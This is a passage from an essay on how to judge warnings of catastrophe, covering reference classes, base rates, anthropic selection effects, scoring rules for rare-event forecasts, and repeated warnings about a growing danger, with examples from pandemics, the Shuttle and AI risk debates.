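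The standard of proof also favours the people who gave the warnings. Hansen and Tickner call an alarm false only if scientists have "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases were still undecided by this standard, including the fear that mobile phones cause brain cancer, so they don't count as false. It is very hard to prove that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Their standard may suit a regulator, but someone estimating a base rate should set the undecided cases aside or give each a probability.

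The survey does give good reason to distrust lists of failed warnings, because about another third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers. For example, two of the critics' books had dismissed acid rain, but an American government programme found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. Counting acid rain as a real danger still slightly overstates how accurate the warnings were, because the same programme found no known harm to most forests. A source who had warned that forests in general were dying would have been mostly wrong.

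In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, an earlier paper on the same 88 cases, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) concluded that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. That conclusion is too strong, because they had not counted how many precautionary regulations there were or how many were needless. The later chapter adds that needless regulations are rare compared with ignored dangers. But its ignored dangers come from a series of reports mostly about ignored dangers, so the comparison can't show which kind of mistake is more common.

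### One warning, several classes

Suppose a virologist warns that an engineered virus could kill a billion people. How often similar warnings have been right depends on which warnings we count as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek explains that we can classify an event in various ways, and that its probability can change with the classification.

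Critics of alarmism often class a warning with past fears about new technology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places the fear of AI after earlier fears of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Civilisation has survived all of these, and the article's explanation is that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". The virologist's warning would fit this class too, but it would fit several others just as well.

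| Class | Record | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of the world's end | None has come true | Many rest on scripture, and a billion deaths would leave most people alive |
| Fears about new technology, as Palladium lists them | Civilisation has survived them all | A fear counts as right only if civilisation ends |
| Fears about new technology, as Mazur counts them | 18 of 31 were valid | Most concerned far smaller harms |
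| Alarms from normal research at recognised institutions | Right more often than Mazur's other alarms | A forecast about a future weapon is not a normal research finding |

Palladium and Mazur both list fears about new technology, but Palladium's list gives a success rate of zero and Mazur's gives 58%, mostly because they define success differently. Palladium also counts warnings that can't be judged yet as failures. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so warnings about the effects of one remain untested, and the worst forecasts about global warming are for decades that have not arrived.

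Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of the reference class problem, though many philosophers regard it as a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. His argument covers the view that a probability is somebody's degree of belief, so a listener can't avoid the problem by calling a credence only a personal judgement. The listener still has to decide which past cases should inform that judgement.

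Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem across many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can sort them by age, postcode or whether they smoke, and see which predictions best match the claims. Nobody has a million warnings about engineered viruses to test in this way, and the outcomes would take longer than a lifetime to observe.

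### The argument that the count starts at zero

Some people who doubt that AI could destroy humanity argue that any estimate should start from zero because no technology has ever driven humans extinct. A looser version of the argument is that people once worried about coffee, which turned out to be safe, so the worry about AI is probably mistaken too.

Scott Alexander, an American blogger, replies to the coffee argument that there is also a long list of dangers people should have taken more seriously. It includes tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Examples of false alarms would be a reason to doubt the next alarm only if false alarms were more common than ignored dangers, and nobody has shown that they are. Alexander also points out that an example is worth very little if the person offering it went looking for one, since everyone knew already that there must have been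 at least one false alarm. (Coffee is an odd choice in any case. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and they did help to.)

He admits to having liked an equally weak argument on his own side, based on the story that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good argument against anyone who is completely certain that something is impossible, but very few people claim that certainty.

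Alexander's ignored dangers need sorting before anyone counts them. Public-health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, so lead is a warning that proved right. A real danger that a source did not warn about is a miss. Misses don't change the share of the source's warnings that are right, but when a source has missed many dangers, its silence is little reassurance.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, Alexander argues that the base rate for AI killing everyone depends on which past events are counted. If there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, the base rate seems to be about 0%. But he says a more intelligent human-like species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and the older species disappeared each time, which seems to give a base rate of about 100%. He borrows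 the name "reference class tennis" for this exchange, in which each side can always respond with another class. Choosing between classes requires an argument about AI itself, which both sides were hoping to avoid.

The class of inventions is the better of the two because its outcomes are clear. In the other class, some of the dozen cases probably don't belong, since a species that slowly evolved into its successor was not killed by it. But AI's critics and defenders disagree about whether AI resembles earlier inventions in the respect that matters, and the hundred cases can't settle that.

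### What a count of zero can prove

Even a perfect class with no catastrophes in it would not show that the risk is zero. Suppose there have been 50 independent cases, each with the same unknown probability p of catastrophe, and none has ended in one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

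If the true risk were any higher than 5.8% per case, a clean record would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of occurring.

For a best estimate, people often use Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. With no catastrophes in 50 cases, it gives (0 + 1)/(50 + 2), or about 1.9%. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, we thought every chance of catastrophe per case from 0 to 100% equally likely, which is hard to justify for the end of the world. Someone with good reason to start with a much lower estimate should end with a much lower one. But the rule helps correct the feeling that 50 cases without a catastrophe are a lot, because on its assumptions the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 50 cases is still about half.

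Fifty cases also can't distinguish well between small risks. If each case carried a 1% risk, there would still be a 61% chance of a clean record, so a clean record is only about 1.7 times as likely if the risk is zero as if it is 1%. For Alexander's hundred inventions, the upper bound falls to about 3% each, which would be an appalling risk to take with everyone's life.

All this assumes that the cases are independent. If the 50 cases form ten groups, and the warnings in each group are either all right or all wrong, there are effectively ten cases and the upper bound rises to 26%. Fifty warnings based on the same mistaken population forecast count as closer to one case than to fifty.

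A long record can support a much stronger conclusion. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction, based on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the risk is a constant μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of one in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about one chance in a million of surviving this long, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower than one in 14,000. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten. If the count starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the annual risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival is one in 870,000.

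These bounds cover asteroids, volcanoes and natural dangers that nobody has thought of, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that the bounds do not cover dangers our ancestors never faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and surviving that long rules out only an annual extinction risk above about 3.6%, at the 95% level. Few people who worry about nuclear war would put the risk near that high, so the record is hardly evidence against them. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent, so estimates of its likelihood are deeply uncertain.

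### Why survivors always count zero

Another problem with counting extinctions is that nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Anyone who counts past human extinctions will get zero, whether the risk has been tiny or our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this observation selection effect in the collider debate.

They also gave an extreme example in which intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear. In that case, they argued, the Earth's survival for that long cannot rule out even a sterilising catastrophe every thousand years in a typical region of space, because observers exist only in regions that happened to escape. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* they looked for evidence that this selection effect would not distort. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the big bang. If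 cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before one struck. They concluded from this, with 95% confidence, that the worst kind of catastrophe happens less than once in 2.5 billion years on average.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, used a toy model to measure the distortion. Let P be the chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives one. Take 1,000 planets, with P at 50% and Q at 10%. Eruptions strike 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also live on the 500 planets that had no eruption. So only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was one in two. Inhabitants who took their own history at face value would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. In general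 the factor is:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied the idea to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and argued that estimates from past frequencies are systematically too low for catastrophes that observers could not survive. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe. They wrote that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone.

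Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this ignores what we learn from having survived. Suppose Q is still 10%, and the geological record covers eleven periods and shows one eruption, which humanity survived. The true chance of an eruption per period might be one in two or one in eleven. At one in two, only about 0.14% of planets would still have people after eleven periods, but at one in eleven 39% would. Survival is therefore about 280 times as likely at the lower chance. Among the planets that still have people, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is one in two. This is the distortion that Ćirković and colleagues noticed, and it is real. But dividing 280 by about four still leaves odds of 72 to 1 in favour of one in eleven, which is the frequency in the record.

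Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She could have watched humanity die out, but she sees that it has lasted a very long time and reasonably concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about eruptions. Thomas sees no reason for Jack to conclude differently merely because he would not have existed if humanity had died out. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay, has a similar example in which catastrophes kill nobody but may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. This removes the selection effect without changing the probabilities, and people who see a blue sky have learned something about how often catastrophes happen.

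The main question is whether Jack should take his own existence as given before he looks at any evidence, or count it as part of the evidence. If he takes it as given, he can learn nothing from his survival. Thomas thinks Jack should count it as evidence, but concedes that philosophers still disagree about how to reason from facts about who and where one is. Thomas's argument seems stronger, because if Jack took his existence as given, he and Jill could share every fact about the Earth's volcanoes and still have to disagree about how dangerous the volcanoes are.

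For natural risks, the dispute makes less practical difference than one might expect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accounted for the selection effect using several models of how long a species needs before it can study its own past. In the simplest model, their upper bounds on extinction risk less than doubled. If the risk had been very high, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would see a short history behind them, but ours is long. The bounds fail only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years, which the researchers find implausible.

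Thomas's reply lets the sceptics count their record of zero catastrophes as evidence, but for new technologies that record is still short. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed for only eighty-one years.

The selection problem mostly doesn't affect smaller disasters. If Q is 100%, so that somebody is certain to survive and record the disaster, Ćirković's factor is exactly 1, meaning no distortion. With P at 50% and Q at 99%, it is 1.005, an error of half a per cent. Plagues such as the Black Death, famines, world wars and financial crashes leave many survivors to record them. The effect therefore excuses far fewer failed warnings than people sometimes claim. It can excuse a failed warning of human extinction, but not a failed forecast of a global recession or a germ attack with a million casualties.

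### Choosing a class

A list of past warnings can show how often warnings were right only if warnings that came true could have been included. Lawless's list meets this condition because he was collecting controversies, many of which were still unresolved. A list of "failed prophecies" has a success rate of zero by definition, and so does almost any list that someone compiles from memory to show that people worry too much.

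Each past warning on the list should also be scored on the same outcome that the new warning describes. "The danger was real", "the regulation was justified" and "civilisation collapsed" are different outcomes, and a danger can easily be real without bringing civilisation anywhere near collapse.

The past warnings counted should share with the new one whatever made them right or wrong, so the record of failed prophets should not be used against a virologist who works from laboratory results. If the virologist had instead relied on a mathematical model that had exaggerated the last five outbreaks, those five would be an excellent comparison. It helps to write down the rule for which warnings count before looking at how they turned out, and to ask whether one would still accept the rule if it had given the opposite answer.

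Often two or three reasonable classes of past warnings will pass these tests but give different rates. A listener should then use a range and give more weight to evidence about the particular danger. If the classes all give about 2%, it should take strong evidence to move the listener far from 2%. If one gives 1% and another 50%, the listener has learned very little from either.

A listener can assess the virologist's warning in two steps, first whether the hazard is real and then whether it would kill a billion people. Mazur's survey suggests that roughly half of serious technological health alarms point to a real hazard. Very few real hazards kill a billion people, and even the 1918 influenza killed only about a twentieth of that number. If a listener guesses that 2% of real hazards of this kind would be that deadly, the starting credence is about 1%. The 2% is the weak part of the estimate,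 because the record consists of natural diseases and the warning is about an engineered one. The virologist should therefore focus her argument on that figure, which her critics can't estimate from a list of old prophecies.

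## What a run of unfulfilled low-probability warnings shows

Suppose the virologist has given 20 such warnings during her career, each about a different danger and each putting the chance of a catastrophe by a stated date at 1%. All the dates have passed without a catastrophe, and a critic says this shows that she exaggerates. Other people's past warnings may not settle whether she does, but because she gave numbers, a listener can test the accusation against her own record.

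There are two hypotheses to compare. She may be calibrated, meaning that things to which she gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Or all her probabilities may be too high by some factor k. If she states a probability p, the chance that no catastrophe follows is 1 − p if she is calibrated and 1 − p/k if she exaggerates. With n warnings about independent dangers these chances multiply, so after n warnings and no catastrophe the likelihood ratio in favour of exaggeration is:

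[(1 − p/k) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

The table shows the results for 20 warnings from a source that may exaggerate risks tenfold. The listener starts by thinking the source is equally likely to be accurate or exaggerating, so their initial credence in a 1% warning is 0.55%, halfway between 1% and 0.1%.

| Stated probability | Chance of no catastrophe in 20, if calibrated | The same, if ten times too high | Likelihood ratio for exaggeration | Credence in the next warning, before and after |
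|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 98% | 1.2 | 0.55% → 0.51% |
| 10% | 12% | 82% | 6.7 | 5.5% → 2.2% |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 36% | 376,000 | 27.5% → 5% |

A run of unfulfilled warnings counts heavily against a source who was confident in them, but hardly at all against one who gave each a small probability. If a perfectly calibrated virologist gave 20 warnings at 1% each, there would be no catastrophe about four times in five, so a critic who objects to such a run is objecting to the normal result. It would take about 255 such warnings, all unfulfilled, to reach a likelihood ratio of 10 against the virologist.

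Accusing her of a larger exaggeration makes almost no difference. Even if all her dangers were imaginary, the ratio after 20 warnings would be only 1.22. If the listener already put the odds that she exaggerates at, say, 9 to 1, the record would raise them only to about 11 to 1. The critic may well be right about her, but he needs other evidence to show it.

The record of the source who kept saying 50% is decisive evidence that she exaggerates, but only weak evidence of how much. Twenty harmless outcomes are only about 2.5 times as likely if her figures are 100 times too high as if they are 10 times too high. The 5% in the last row therefore comes mostly from the choice of k = 10, and a listener who took larger exaggerations seriously would arrive at a lower probability.

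### One disaster outweighs a long silence

If a catastrophe does happen, the likelihood ratio for exaggeration falls by a factor of k, where k is how many times too high the source's probabilities are suspected to be. For a source that warns at 1% and may be exaggerating tenfold, one catastrophe offsets the evidence from about 255 unfulfilled warnings.

NASA's Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a vehicle when Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the formula above, the first 24 flights favoured the managers' estimate by a ratio of only about 1.3, while the 25th favoured the engineers' estimate by a ratio of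 1,000. Yet Feynman found that, before the accident, officials had repeatedly treated the success of earlier flights as evidence that it was safe to accept the same risk again.

Standard statistical tests can lead to a similar mistake. Banks forecast how large their losses might be, often choosing a figure that the day's loss should exceed only one day in 40. If the loss stays below two rival forecasts, the difference between their scores depends only on the forecasts, so anyone could have calculated it the day before. Coelho (2026) therefore argues in *Comparing tail forecasts* that the effective sample size is the number of days when losses exceed a forecast, which is about six in a 250-day period. When such days are scarce, a widely used test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, whichever is better. When Coelho compared six models on seven stock indices, 18.4% of the test's significant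 results favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious one.

People make the opposite mistake when they assess forecasters only after a disaster, because this favors those who always predict one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who added a large constant to each of the same forecasts. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large. But when they scored only the forecasts for the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better.

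In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court confirmed their acquittal in 2015. In the days before the earthquake, the estimated chance of a large one nearby was around 1 in 1,000, according to *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021). To judge that estimate fairly, one would also have to count the many times forecasters gave similar odds and no earthquake followed.

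### Are small probabilities impossible to refute?

If 20 harmless outcomes hardly count against a source who gave each catastrophe a 1% chance, she can apparently keep assigning 1% to any catastrophe she names. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes this objection to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

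Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better score under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

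These large numbers arise partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so random variation in their scores on ordinary events obscures the honest forecaster's small advantage on rare ones. If both answered the same questions, their scores on everything above 1% would be identical and cancel out. A similar calculation then suggests that about a thousand questions with true probabilities below 1% would be enough to detect exaggeration under the first method. Weather forecasters or insurers might collect that many cases, but nobody has a thousand resolved warnings of global catastrophe from one person, so the objection still holds for such warnings.

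If the record can't show that a source exaggerates small risks, a critic who says "she has been wrong 20 times" has almost no evidence of exaggeration.

#### Which score to use

The scoring method matters a lot for rare events. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Squaring makes the difference between forecasts of 1% and 0.1% almost disappear. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. Someone who always gave the base rate would average about 0.149. Someone who foresaw all the rare events perfectly, but had no skill on the coin-flips, would only lower that to 0.125.

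A reckless forecast can also get a better Brier score than a sensible one. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) gives the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening. A forecaster who calls it impossible gets a better score, on average, than one who gives it 25%. Serafini and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero will on average score better than any forecast more than twice the true probability, however small that probability is.

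The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It treats 1% and 0.1% as a factor of ten apart, and a forecaster who calls something impossible gets a score of minus infinity if it happens. When nothing happens, two forecasters' scores differ by the logarithm of the ratio used in the table, so adding up log scores is another way of doing the table's calculation. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic score for forecasts of human extinction.

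The log score rewards unsure forecasters for reporting the average of their range, and that is the right thing to report. If someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, her probability for the event is about 5%. This answers Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that the heavy penalty for low numbers pushes unsure forecasters towards the high end of their range.

Counting how often a source was right is much worse than using either score. For a one-in-a-million event, a source who never warns will be right 99.9999% of the time. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, shows that several more sophisticated measures also break down as events become rarer, until a forecaster scores best by always raising the alarm or never raising it. He proposes measures based on the share of events that set off an alarm and the share of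 non-events that do. These work well for loan defaults, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no events from which to calculate the first share.

No scoring method can extract much from a record that contains little information. When Serafini and colleagues compare earthquake forecasts, they allow for a result of "no preference" if the data can't distinguish between them. That is also the sensible conclusion when a source has given 20 warnings at 1% probability each and none of the catastrophes has happened.

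### Evidence that arrives sooner

Most people who expect a catastrophe also expect other things to happen first. The virologist might predict that within three years an amateur laboratory will assemble a certain virus, or that the number of reported laboratory accidents will double. We can check these predictions long before the main one. Karger and colleagues recommend choosing early indicators that are closely related to the long-run danger but not to one another, since five indicators that always move together provide little more evidence than one.

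In 2022 a large forecasting tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) about threats to humanity over various periods. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters so far were about as worried as the others, so their accuracy gave no reason to favor either the higher or the lower estimates of risk.

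This result is disappointing but not very surprising. Many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, and a rule that predicted no change beat the individual forecasters. Such questions do little to distinguish people who understand a danger from people who don't. A surprising event can be much more informative. In July 2025 an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given a 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. This favoured the experts by nearly four to one. It is good evidence about who better understood the pace of AI progress, but someone can be right about that and wrong about whether AI will kill anyone. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

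Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people who have predicted AI milestones well will probably keep doing so. They don't think this skill carries over to predicting extinction, just as a good record on elections would not make someone credible on an alien landing. Replying in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends stated probabilities because they make forecasters accountable and let others track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. Both views can be right, and a record on milestones should raise trust in the parts of a warning that depend on those milestones.

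Karger and colleagues also propose asking good forecasters to predict one another's answers, which gives a score within days. They admit that the forecasters may agree because they share a misconception.

#### Near misses and smaller events

Near misses are often more useful evidence than disasters because they are more common. Suppose a kind of danger produces about ten near misses for every catastrophe. A source who gives each catastrophe a 1% chance then implies about a 10% chance of a near miss. After 20 warnings with no near misses, the likelihood ratio for tenfold exaggeration would be 6.7, as in the second row of the table, instead of 1.2. Several near misses would support her estimates even if no catastrophe had occurred.

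The Shuttle's record before Challenger was of this second kind. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets on several earlier flights. In one case the gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. People who look only at whether the disaster happened will record a flight with eroded rings as a success.

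Records of similar systems can help too. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The safety officer's count gave a much better idea of the risk than 24 successful Shuttle flights could, though NASA's managers objected that those rockets had carried no crew.

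Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, this works because asteroids are a purely physical system. Small disease outbreaks are a weaker guide to an engineered pandemic, since the person designing the germ may be trying to make it unlike any natural one.

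### Adding up the claims

One check needs no waiting at all. If a source warns of many dangers, a listener can combine the probabilities and ask whether the total is believable. Suppose she gives each of ten independent dangers a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten independent dangers a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so her individually modest figures together imply that a catastrophe is more likely than not. If the dangers had been just as large for the past thirty years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout that time would have been only about 4%. Unless she thinks the dangers have grown, she should lower some of her figures.

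The calculation also works in reverse. Rees gave a 50% chance of a terrible setback to civilisation this century, covering about a dozen dangers. If the dangers were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 5.6%. On those assumptions, a reader cannot consistently find 5.6% reasonable for each danger and 50% absurd for all of them together.

The probabilities must all refer to the same period and the same degree of harm. A 10% chance of a million deaths this century can't simply be combined with a 10% chance of extinction by 2035. The dangers may also be linked, since a world war would make a germ attack more likely. Such links make the chance of at least one catastrophe lower than 65%, though it can't fall below 10%. But the expected number of catastrophes remains one per decade, because decades with any catastrophe would tend to have several.

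A source who has never worked out the combined probability of their warnings may give inconsistent answers. Karger and colleagues warn that people often give a set of outcomes a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give the separate outcomes. They also note that people tend to give too much weight to a tiny probability once a question draws attention to it, so ten separate questions may produce ten inflated answers. If the virologist says 10% for each of ten independent dangers but 20% for at least one of them happening, she has contradicted herself, since 20% overall would allow only about 2.2% each. The contradiction doesn't show which figure is wrong, but a listener can point it out and ask her.

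People who offer reassurance should make the same calculation. Someone who dismisses a thousand independent dangers because each has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening must also accept a 63% chance that at least one of them will happen.

### Warnings without numbers or dates

Many sources warn only that something "could" happen or is "a real possibility", which leaves the formula without a value for p. If "could" might mean anything from 1% to 30%, the likelihood ratio for tenfold exaggeration after 20 harmless outcomes ranges from 1.2 to about 680. The source can claim to have meant 1% if nothing happens and point to the warning if something does.

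A warning without a date can never be counted as unfulfilled. Even a dated warning, such as Rees's 50% estimate for the century, should count only for the part of the period that has passed.

Scoring a warning also requires defining the outcome, and a definition precise enough to score may no longer describe what people were worried about. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on mathematics, physics and computer science exams.

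Vague sources have an unfair advantage because their warnings are hard to prove wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich put dates on some of his predictions of famine, so critics could show that they were wrong. A writer who said only that famine threatened humanity would have had nothing to retract. A listener should treat the second writer's record as untested rather than free of errors, and ask how likely the writer thought famine was, by what date, and what would count as being wrong.

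## Repeated warnings about one growing danger

The virologist's 20 warnings were about 20 different dangers, so a listener could not infer the size of the next danger from the outcome of the last. Other sources warn repeatedly about a single process as it grows, such as a patient raising a dose or companies building increasingly powerful AI. The harm may occur only once, so a source who is right about it can still have given many earlier warnings that were not followed by harm.

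In an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. His doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine, and the doctor warns him not to take more. After he is also fine at 250 mg and 500 mg, he thinks the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong three times. Then he takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" is not a failed prediction.

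He is right about the doctor, who never said that 100 mg would kill anyone. But the story is persuasive partly because of its ending. Everything up to 500 mg would have gone the same way if the drug had been harmless at every dose, so a patient who has just survived 500 mg doesn't know whether a higher dose would harm him.

### What each safe dose shows

Suppose the patient can raise the dose in ten steps. Before the first step, he thinks there is a 50% chance that no dose is fatal. If there is a fatal dose, he thinks it is equally likely to be reached at any of the ten steps.

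It helps to imagine that he has picked one of 20 bottles at random. Ten contain harmless drugs. The other ten contain drugs that kill at step one, step two and so on up to step ten. Each safe step rules out one bottle. After five safe steps 15 bottles remain, of which five are deadly and one will kill him at the next step. In general, after n safe steps:

credence that a fatal dose exists = (10 − n)/(20 − n)

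chance that the next step is fatal = 1/(20 − n)

| Safe steps so far | Credence that a fatal dose exists | Chance that the next step is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 7 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

The patient is right that the doctor's case has weakened, because several of the deadly bottles are gone. But the next dose is also riskier than the first one was, as the doctor says, because the bottle that would kill at the next step is now one of fewer. An honest doctor would therefore become less sure that the drug is deadly but, until the last step, more worried about the next dose. This could easily sound to an impatient listener as if the doctor were changing the story.

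Counting the doctor's unfulfilled warnings is a poor way to judge them. Even if the bottle is deadly, a doctor who warns before every step will give an average of 4.5 unfulfilled warnings before the one that comes true. Safe doses are still some evidence against the danger, though, and Alexander's lesson would be too generous if it implied otherwise. Five safe doses should cut the patient's credence in a fatal dose from 50% to 33%.

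The risk also depends on how much the dose increases at each step. In Alexander's story the increases get bigger, and the last one doubles the dose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no dose up to 1,000 mg is fatal, and that otherwise the fatal dose is equally likely to be any amount up to 1,000 mg. The first 100 mg then carries a 5% risk. For a patient who has survived 500 mg, the jump to 1,000 mg carries a 33% risk, because it covers half the range.

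### When the next step gets safer

The risk in the table rises because the danger is spread evenly over the steps, and a slightly different spread can make it fall. Surviving the first step leaves 95% of the original probability, so a second step that started at 4.75% would now carry a 5% risk, the same as the first. If the patient had initially given the second step 4.5%, its risk would now be 4.7%, lower than the first step's.

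The risk falls fast with each safe step if the early steps were thought more likely to be fatal. Suppose there is still a 50% chance that no dose is fatal, but a 25% chance that the first step is the one that is fatal, a 12.5% chance that the second is, and half as much for each later step. After five safe steps, the sixth has only a 1.5% chance of being fatal.

The risk also falls if a dangerous drug is equally likely to kill at each dose, whatever its size. Suppose half of such drugs are harmless and the other half have a 10% chance of killing at each step. The first step again carries a 5% risk. After five safe steps, the credence that the drug is dangerous is 37%, and the risk of the next step is 3.7%. After nine, they are 28% and 2.8%. The fable works the same way, since quiet nights are evidence that wolves are rare.

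A listener therefore needs some reason to think that the danger depends on how far the process has gone, and some idea of the point at which the danger is likely to start, and the safe steps can't provide either. People can also be wrong that a process will keep growing. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) quotes the historian Arnold Toynbee, who wrote after the Second World War that wars had been getting more intense and that the latest was not the climax, but no greater war followed.

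Surviving one step may also make later steps less dangerous. The patient might develop a tolerance, and engineers might learn from accidents with weak AI systems how to control stronger ones. The table leaves this out, so it will overstate the danger of later steps when people learn quickly enough.

### Warnings that can always be postponed

In the table, the credence in a fatal dose is zero after ten safe steps. A real doctor could reply that the fatal dose must be at step 11 and, if that step is safe too, at step 12. Only the patient's death would settle the matter, so critics reasonably object that such a warning can't be tested.

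Mueller, an American political scientist, also complains that people who see a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade can claim to have been "90 percent right" if everyone is still here in ten years. He is correct that ten years of survival would hardly test a 10% warning, but it would also be little evidence that the estimate was right.

A doctor can make the warning testable by stating a range in advance. If the doctor says that any fatal dose lies within ten steps, the warning is wrong if the patient survives all ten. A range of 1,000 steps is much harder to refute, because nine safe steps would lower the credence in a fatal dose only from 50% to 49.8%. But the doctor must then also put the risk of the next step at about 0.05%, which makes it hard to call the next dose an emergency. A source who warns of urgent danger but claims a long range when challenged is using two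 different estimates.

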